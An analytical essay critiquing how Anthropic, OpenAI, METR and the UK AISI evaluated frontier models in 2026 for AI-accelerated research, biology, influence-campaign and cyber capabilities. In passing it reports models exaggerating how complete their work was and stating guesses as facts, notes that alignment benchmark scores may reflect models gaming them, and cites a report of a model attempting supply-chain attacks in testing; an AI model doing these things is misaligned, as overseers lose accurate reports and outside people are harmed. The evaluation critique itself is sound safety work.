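Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, the new approach put less emphasis on whether a model had crossed particular thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

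By September, Anthropic had stopped running the automated research tests. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic explains that recent models have exceeded the best human results on many of them, and that the scores no longer play a significant part in deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. It used several other kinds of evidence to conclude that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold.

The most important was staff's extensive daily use of the model before its release. Anthropic collected cases in which the model did worse than a skilled researcher would. It often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to verify important claims and ignored key instructions. It sometimes repeated actions that were not working, or destroyed its own work. Anthropic describes these faults in general terms, without quoting examples.

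METR's limited tests of Mythos 5.1 support this picture. The model was markedly better than Anthropic's earlier public models at the training speed contest, where every attempt gets a clear score, but it was below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgement. An Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed had the same impression.

Anthropic also has a newer test, CoBench. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more, so a lower score is evidence that a model can't replace them.

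CoBench is much like the retired second suite, and it too has a score below which Anthropic is willing to rule the capability out. Its problems are more realistic, but they test diagnosis and not the choice of what to research, which METR considers one of the models' weaker skills. The problem set had also grown since the August risk report. Anthropic disclosed this, warned readers not to compare scores from the old and new sets directly, and reported all three models' scores on the new set.

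Anthropic tracks the overall pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0), Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5. All three were above the trend from before Mythos Preview by a similar margin. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and that progress had since continued at its earlier pace.

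Finally, Anthropic has internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. It redacted many of these from its public risk report, so readers have only its conclusion that they did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. The company acknowledges that the measures lag and that it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration.

Staff estimates of their own productivity cannot fill this gap. The median respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. According to METR, staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, yet Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. Both estimates could be right because, as Kwa explains, faster coding can raise output only so far when other work is a bottleneck. If that other work takes half of a team's time, the team can at most double its output,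 even if coding becomes instant. METR also suspects that the fourfold figure was too high.

### Had progress doubled?

In November 2026, METR published the most thorough outside examination of these internal measures so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

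METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

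In September, Anthropic had interpreted much of the rise in the same index as a single jump. Suppose the index normally rises by 10 points a year. If one model adds a one-time jump of 9 points, the index rises by 19 points that year, or 1.9 times the usual amount, and by 10 again the next year. If research has become faster, the index rises by 19 points in both years. It is hard to tell these cases apart with a single year of data, so METR needed other evidence. Most of the evidence it found most informative is redacted.

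METR's figures don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which applies only to the acceleration due to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's interval, and the threshold of 2 is well within that range. The estimate would be somewhat higher if the baseline were progress without AI, because AI was already helping researchers in 2024 and 2025.

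METR criticised how Anthropic had described this uncertainty in August. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The public version of the risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than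 two".

METR was right. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. American courts have to allow for measurement error when an IQ score is just above 70, and a developer should do the same when its estimate is just under a danger threshold. Anthropic had done so in private, and the public needed to know that too.

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current models. But it had just released Mythos 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model's system card did not treat the threshold as crossed. Mowshowitz objected under a heading that accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers.

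The two statements are compatible if the card described what Mythos 5.2 could do and the filing described where the company was heading. Anthropic had already written in September that its assessment of overall acceleration was not closely tied to individual models. METR's central figures are also consistent with AI not yet having doubled the observed pace. Even so, a threshold is of little use to anyone who wants to know which safeguards should apply if a company can meet it in a securities filing but not in a system card within about a day.

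Counting expected progress is sensible because Anthropic's measures lag. By the time they show a sustained doubling, the company may have been past the threshold for months. But outsiders find a forecast even harder to check than an estimate of present progress.

### Whether anyone can check the judgement

Mowshowitz describes these risk assessments as "a function of vibes". In his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is somewhat better than the last, and decides whether that is enough. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but worries that a series of small improvements may add up to a dangerous one without Anthropic catching it in any single assessment. In another post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore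 the result. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Citing the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game them. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one.

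METR's own assessment of Anthropic falls short of this standard because of the redactions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see, much as they had to trust Anthropic's in August. That is still an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models and reached a less comfortable conclusion.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if the evidence includes research methods that work, publishing it could speed up the progress that the threshold is meant to warn about.

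Anthropic also has a strong case for judging models by daily use. In the Opus 4.6 card, it argued that measuring the real effects of AI on its research could be more efficient, and eventually more accurate, than another fixed set of tasks. Staff give a model thousands of varied jobs, including the vague and tedious ones that test writers leave out, and they notice when it misunderstands what a project is for. A saturated test shows none of this. The considered opinion of people who have worked with a model for weeks is better evidence of whether it can replace them than a perfect score on old tasks.

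But the staff know which model they are judging and what depends on the answer, and their employer wants to release it. Their idea of what a competent researcher does may also change as they hand over more of their work to models. Anthropic's staff judge each model afresh, whereas exam boards use expert judgement to set a pass mark and then apply the same mark to every candidate.

Anthropic could make these judgements easier to check without giving away its research methods. It could publish all the answers to a staff survey, before and after any follow-up, and ask the same people about an older model to see whether their standards have changed. It could also state in advance what evidence would change its mind, as it has already done with CoBench. If Anthropic keeps publishing CoBench scores and a future model scores above 85%, it will have to explain why it still thinks the model can't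 replace its researchers.

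## Anthropic's biology and influence tests: one rebuilt, one dropped, one declared inconclusive

By September 2026 Anthropic had retired its automated AI research tests but was still running its biology tests, which bear on two weapons thresholds. The lower threshold is for models that can help with known weapons, and Anthropic already treats its strongest models as past it. The higher is for models that can replace the specialists who could develop new weapons, and Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it. The system card for that model also records changes to several of the biology tests, made for different reasons.

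### The rebuilt virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory, often with a picture to interpret. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, its 322 questions test knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. Experts averaged 0.221, or about 22%, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that as notable.

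Anthropic recently updated its version of the test so that it could control how long newer models think before answering. It judged that the update "maintains parity" with the old version, and gave two models' scores on both:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.58 |

Anthropic is right that the score changes don't matter for the lower threshold, which is the experts' average of 0.221. The lowest score in the table is 0.33 above that average, about eight times the largest change of 0.04.

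They do matter to anyone who wants to know which model is better. Opus 5 led by 0.03 on the old version, and Mythos 5 leads by 0.04 on the new one. The two models' average score barely changed, from 0.575 to 0.57, so two versions can have similar averages and still rank the models differently. No sensible conversion formula can fix this, because it would have to turn the higher old score into the lower new one. If Anthropic had set a passing score of 0.57 for some more demanding purpose, only Opus 5 would have passed on the old version and only Mythos 5 on the new one.

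The reversal may be due to chance. If a model answers each of the 322 questions once and gets about 57% right, its score has a standard error of at most 0.028. The reversal is a swing of 0.07 across four scores, whose combined standard error could be as large as 0.055, so chance could easily produce it. If Anthropic ran every question ten times, the combined standard error would be at most 0.017, and the new software would almost certainly have changed the models' relative results. Anthropic averages over repeated trials, but it quotes the old scores without margins of error, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

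A proper parity study would first state how large a change would matter, then show that the true change is smaller. A margin of 0.1 would be strict enough for a cutoff that is 0.33 away. With ten runs of every question, the 95% range for Opus 5's change would be roughly −0.064 to −0.016, which is inside the margin. With a single run, the range could be −0.12 to 0.04, which extends outside the margin, so the study would fail to show parity even for this undemanding purpose. Ranking Mythos 5.1 against Mythos 5, which are 0.01 apart, would need a far tighter margin, and neither of the measured changes would fit inside it.

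The study should also include weaker models that score around 0.2, because agreement at 0.55 is poor evidence of agreement at the cut, and these weaker models are the ones that could still fall on either side of it. It should report how many questions each model refused on each version, because a software update that changed how often a model refuses, or how the test counts refusals, would move its score without any change in the model's capability. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the VCT with the Center for AI Safety, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related tests, and it corrects scores for refusals before comparing models.

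VCT scores can still rise, and SecureBio reports a new record from a model it tested before release. But once models had clearly outscored the experts, the test could add little to decisions about the lower threshold, and Anthropic has no VCT cutoff score for the higher one. The test's main remaining use is comparing models, where the evidence of parity is weakest.

### The DNA screening test

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio built a test of whether a model can design sequences that get past this screening and would still work biologically. It covers ten pathogens and marks each design on five criteria. Anthropic set a "low concern" level, which a model reaches if it meets all five criteria for all ten pathogens by at least one method.

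Mythos 5.1 met all five for only one pathogen, which is well short of the mark and far from the test's ceiling. Anthropic still intends to drop the test from future system cards because it doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether the designs would work. The automatic scoring can reject approaches that might be valid and pass designs that would not function.

Because the scoring can err in both directions, the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound. If the model gets one out of ten, perhaps none of its designs would have worked and the scoring wrongly passed one, or perhaps five would have worked and it wrongly rejected four. More attempts would reduce the random error but wouldn't fix this problem, and neither would harder pathogens.

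Anthropic handled the retirement well. It had raised the same doubt in earlier cards, and it published the scores again "for completeness". It also had little to gain from dropping the DNA test, which gave the only reassuring result among the automated tests for the lower threshold. Mythos 5.1 still fell short on that test, but it passed Anthropic's marks on the VCT and on both of the longer virology tasks, where it scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a mark of 0.80.

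There is a case for keeping part of the test, because evaluators can check whether a design gets past a particular screening program by running the program. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a similar task, on which a version of OpenAI's model without safeguards set a new high score. It found a known but impractical way past a commercial screening program on most of its attempts, while the version with safeguards refused the task. Companies that screen orders would presumably want to know that. In Anthropic's test, however, all the models already had full marks on the two criteria that cover screening and ease of manufacture. They differed only on the other three, which cover biological function and which Anthropic doesn't trust, so keeping only the first two would have left it with a saturated test.

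When a developer retires a test because it lacks validity, the developer should again treat it as unknown whether the model has the ability. The low score on the DNA test should no longer count as evidence that models can't design such sequences. This makes little practical difference here, since Anthropic already applies the protections for the lower threshold.

### New metrics for the RNA task

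For the higher threshold, Anthropic uses a task from Dyno Therapeutics. A model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed measurement. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours, and each model makes eight attempts with a similar time limit. The sequences are unpublished, so leaked answers are much less of a concern than with a public benchmark.

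Anthropic used to report only the score of the model's best design and how well the model's ranking of all the test sequences matched the true ranking. Since Claude Mythos 5 in June, it has also reported the median score of the model's designs and how well the model ranks the top 5% of sequences. Anthropic says the new metrics show differences between recent models more effectively.

Suppose two models each propose 20 designs, and the best from each scores 0.95, but the first model's median is 0.40 and the second's is 0.80. Under the old metric, the two models tie. A team that can make and test all 20 designs ends up with 0.95 from either model, but a team that can test only one or two would much prefer the second. The median therefore measures a real ability, though a slightly different one from the ability the test originally measured.

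Choosing a metric after seeing the results risks mistaking luck for a real difference between models. If two models are equally good and an evaluator tries 20 unrelated metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Metrics calculated from the same eight attempts are closely related, so the real risk is lower. But Anthropic picked these metrics because they separated models, which is the selection rule most exposed to this error. The proper check is whether the metrics also separate models released after Anthropic chose them.

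A developer free to choose the metric could also choose its conclusion. Before Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 had the best single attempt at ranking all the sequences, and Mythos 5 had the best at ranking the top 5%. A company that wanted to call either model the less capable one at biology could have picked a metric that supported the claim.

Anthropic avoided most of this by leaving its cut scores on the old metrics. The first cut is the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the second is the best participant's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the first on both old metrics, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human. The new metrics have no cuts, and Anthropic uses them only to describe how models differ. This is partly to be fair to the participants, whose incentives followed the original scoring. Someone who knows that only their best design counts can take risks on the others,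 and will then score worse on a median than they could have.

This arrangement can't last indefinitely, because the metrics with cuts separate recent models less well. If Anthropic wants a cut on the median, it should set the number before it tests the next model, and preferably collect results from people who know that the median counts. New participants would also help because the 57 results go back to 2018. Software for this work has improved a great deal since then, so the 75th percentile of the whole group may be easier to reach than the 75th percentile of specialists working today.

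### What trials with people add

A benchmark can't help rule out a dangerous capability if models match or beat the experts on it. By September, they did so on nearly all of Anthropic's automated biology tests. Anthropic calls these tests necessary but not sufficient for judging models of this class. Its argument that Mythos 5.1 is below the higher threshold therefore depends on evidence from people who worked with the model.

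Experts in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Reviewers complained that the model presented guesses as figures, made overoptimistic plans, and tended to arrive at the same design however they phrased the request. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others kept working from them.

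None of this would show up in a test with an answer key, and it bears directly on whether the model can replace a specialist. But the reviewers generally used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects that this version had worse faults than the finished model. The reviews may therefore understate what the finished model can do, as a low score from a badly prompted model would, which makes them weaker evidence for ruling out a dangerous capability. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly lowers its confidence.

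Another exercise was less reassuring. Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in using language models, and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario.

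If that held for weapons development, it would be evidence that the model was approaching the higher threshold. But five teams are far too few to settle the question. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, luck alone would produce that result one time in ten. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have done without it. Seven of the nine participants did think the task would have been impossible without the model.

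Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, with one scenario on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare earths. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which suggests that the models' usefulness nearly doubled within two months. But no plan has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests that the plans still wouldn't work. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below the higher threshold.

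Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but asks what number would have changed it. OpenAI's tests of o3 drew the same complaint. Anthropic could answer it by deciding before the next exercise what feasibility score would change its conclusion. For instance, if a generalist team scored 6 out of 10, Anthropic might have to treat the model as past the threshold until further trials showed otherwise.

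Trials with people are slow, expensive and usually small, but they are the only tests here that measure what a person achieves with a model.

### The influence test

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns has no such people in it. The company introduced the test with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, and revised its method in July. A model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, which ban accounts and limit posting much as real ones do. In one scenario it tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic tests versions with reduced safety training, since the finished models refuse both tasks, and reports the median of eight attempts at the highest difficulty:

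| Model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The relevant threshold, called Tier 2, comes from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that sets out how the company meets its legal obligations. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

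Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets are simulated by Claude. A test with simulated targets can't show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their new beliefs.

Saturation is a poor reason, because a ceiling undermines a rule-out, not a rule-in. It would matter here only if the Tier 2 range were so close to the ceiling that models on either side of the threshold scored about the same, and Anthropic does not say where the range begins. The test also still worked for weaker models. Three weeks later, Anthropic used its influence campaign test to place Claude Opus 5.5 above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1 in Opus 5.5's card.

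The objection about simulated people is much stronger. Half of the Tier 2 definition concerns what happens in people's minds, but the test includes no people. A simulated voter may be easier to persuade than a real one, or may respond to arguments that another Claude model is unusually good at producing. Outside evidence doesn't settle how real people would respond. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) finds that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether the campaigns change public opinion.

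People who run such campaigns, however, evidently find weaker models worth using. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the operators were using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Mythos class. This doesn't prove that they persuaded anyone, but it makes it hard to dismiss a 29.5 on the simulation as irrelevant to real campaigns.

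"Inconclusive" is therefore a fair description of the evidence about persuasion, but it is too weak for the operational half of the definition, which the test shows fairly clearly is met. The label is less satisfactory as a decision. When Anthropic had similar doubts about the lower threshold for biological weapons, it treated its models as having passed that threshold. It could do the same here and apply whatever safeguards Tier 2 calls for until it has a better test. Instead, it says it is continuing to improve its safeguards while it develops a more realistic evaluation.

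That evaluation will be hard to build because nobody can ethically test a voter suppression campaign on real voters. Researchers could ask volunteers to talk with the model for several weeks, after telling them that it may try to persuade them of something harmless, such as which of two fictional charities deserves a donation. A month later, they could check whether the belief has lasted. A second group would talk to skilled human persuaders as a baseline. A large, lasting effect would be strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a weak effect wouldn't rule it out, because the volunteers would be on their guard, unlike the targets of a covert campaign.

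## Cybersecurity tests: replaced by harder ones, again and again

Anthropic rebuilt one of its biology tests and dropped another, but in cybersecurity, evaluators have mostly responded to high scores by building harder tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has done so since 2023. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI first questioned models in chat, then moved to capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag.

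A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. So evaluators started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through on its own. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* introduced two of AISI's ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. The other simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

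The scores below for OpenAI's puzzles come from Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, and the scores for OpenAI's cyber range come from its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Test | Introduced | Early result | Later result | How long it separated leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level puzzles | by April 2025 | no model solved any | 73%, April 2026 | at least a year |
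| OpenAI's puzzles | revised July 2025 | 27%, August 2025 | 76%, November 2025 | about six months |
| OpenAI's Cyber Range | April 2025 | 9 of 15 scenarios, November 2025 model | 12 of 15, February 2026 | ten months, with scenarios added |
| AISI's The Last Ones | early 2026 | 16 of 32 steps on average | finished in 6 of 10 attempts, May 2026 | about three months |
| AISI's Zero Energy | late 2026 | no successes, July 2026 model | 12 of 12 attempts, November 2026 | no time at all for the newest two |

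A model can improve a lot without scoring any higher on a saturated test. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on OpenAI's puzzles, but it passed 12 range scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The same month, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had almost completely saturated the company's cyber tests. Yet Opus 4.6 got only halfway through The Last Ones.

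OpenAI kept its range useful by adding four new scenarios. On the 11 older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9. On the new ones, GPT-5.3-Codex passed two and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed none. The two models can be compared fairly because OpenAI also ran the older one on the new scenarios. It did not do this for GPT-5.2 Thinking, whose published pass rate of 47% counts the four scenarios it never attempted as failures. Its pass rate on the 11 it did attempt was 64%.

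A model passes this range if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing, so the pass rate can approach its ceiling while the model is still unreliable.

### The range that models solved on first use

In April 2026, when Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing the strongest models. By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had also solved the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

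AISI built Zero Energy to last longer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never solved it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

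This is strong evidence for a rule-in, because 12 successes in 12 attempts put the true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes two important limits. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. So the result shows that the models can take over such a network from a foothold inside it, but not whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

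The range can still distinguish the two Astra models by speed and cost. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The tests in the table seem to wear out faster and faster partly because of how evaluators built them. A range that models either solve or fail is in effect one long question, so it can only separate models that can solve it from models that can't. Zero Energy's pass rate separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra perfectly, but after that it could not measure further improvement. AISI's puzzles come in four levels of difficulty, and The Last Ones awards credit for each step, so both could rank models that were far from a perfect score. AISI admits that it cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Scoring the same few models on both ranges with partial credit would allow a rough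 comparison of their difficulty.

### Tests on real software

The cyber tests in Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 include ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Firefox 147 is a version of Mozilla's web browser, and OSS-Fuzz is Google's programme for automatically finding bugs in open-source software. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cyber tests, so the tests as a group could still distinguish between models of that strength.

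ExploitBench may already be near the end of its useful life. It measures whether a model given a vulnerability can develop a complete attack from it. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used it to compare a Chinese model with others. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

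The security lab Irregular, which tests models for several developers, released a new benchmark in late June 2026. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes it as a measure of whether models can carry out realistic offensive tasks. It appears to be FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for two models:

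| FrontierCyber tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Unlike Zero Energy, FrontierCyber still has room to measure stronger models, because its Elite tier is unsolved. Its other tier labels are a weaker guide to how hard the challenges are for models. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three lower tiers, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. A task that seems hard to its writers may not be hard for a model, so Irregular can't assume that its next set of "Hard" challenges will be as difficult as this one.

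Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, also still works. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of it in February, GPT-5.6 Sol later averaged 27%, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%.

Tests that use real software bring back the problem of item drift. Always using the same version of a browser keeps the difficulty fixed, but descriptions of that version's flaws eventually become public and can end up in training data. Asking for undiscovered flaws in the current version rules out leaked answers, but the task gets harder as the maker fixes bugs. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer. A model that finds as many flaws this year as its predecessor found last year may therefore be considerably better.

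### How the computing budget changes the score

Evaluators usually limit how much computing a model may use on each attempt, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this limit rarely mattered until late 2025, because models got stuck early and extra tokens were mostly wasted. Newer models keep making progress as they use more tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

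AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how large the effect can be. Like METR, AISI estimates models' 80% time horizons, using its own puzzles. For the best models, the estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. In February, AISI had estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that pace, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months. An evaluator who raised the budget without disclosing it could therefore report more than a year of apparent progress that came only from the larger budget.

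A new test often comes with a new token budget. Suppose an evaluator replaces a set of puzzles that allowed 2.5 million tokens with a cyber range that allows 100 million. If the next model does well, readers can't tell whether the cause is the model, the type of test or the larger budget. The evaluator could find out by running an older model on both tests with both budgets, as METR did when it changed its tasks and its software together. If that costs too much, it should at least run the older model on the new test with the new budget.

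No single multiplier will convert scores from one token budget to another, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. The budget therefore affects how fast models appear to improve, as well as how capable they appear. AISI found that the trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

The tools given to a model also affect its score. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding software and two earlier models in its own software. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of the network attack challenges, while GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded on all of them. The newer model may have been worse at these challenges, or OpenAI's software may have suited them less well. Nobody can tell without running at least one of the models in both companies' software.

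To rule out a dangerous capability, the test budget should be at least what a plausible attacker could afford. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which is trivial for a criminal gang. Because token prices keep falling, a fixed token limit represents a poorer attacker every year. Fixing the limit in dollars avoids this, but the same model's score can then rise over time. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator announces it.

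AISI's answer is to publish scores across a range of token budgets. A score that is still rising when the tokens run out is only a lower bound, so it can't rule out a capability. This applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, since AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time or tokens. Larger budgets don't help on every test, though, and on a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

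### Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as dangerous without proof

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out.

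OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that all of them had required the same three skills: discovering advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold for each test. A model with High capability should pass all three, so OpenAI can rule out High capability in a model that fails any of them. OpenAI applies the High safeguards to a model that passes all three, even though such a model might still fail against real defenders. It is similarly cautious in its biology tests, where it counts a refusal as a correct answer when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

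Clearing a model in this way is only as reliable as its narrowest failure. OpenAI cleared GPT-5.2-Codex because it was not consistent enough. The test for consistency was CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of flaws in web applications, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the models differed by about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.3-Codex's lead on the Cyber Range was much more convincing. But if OpenAI cleared GPT-5.2-Codex because of its CVE-Bench score, it should probably have treated that model as High too.

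The public also heard two versions of the decision. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. His wording implies that OpenAI had confirmed the model reached that level, when the company had only been unable to rule it out.

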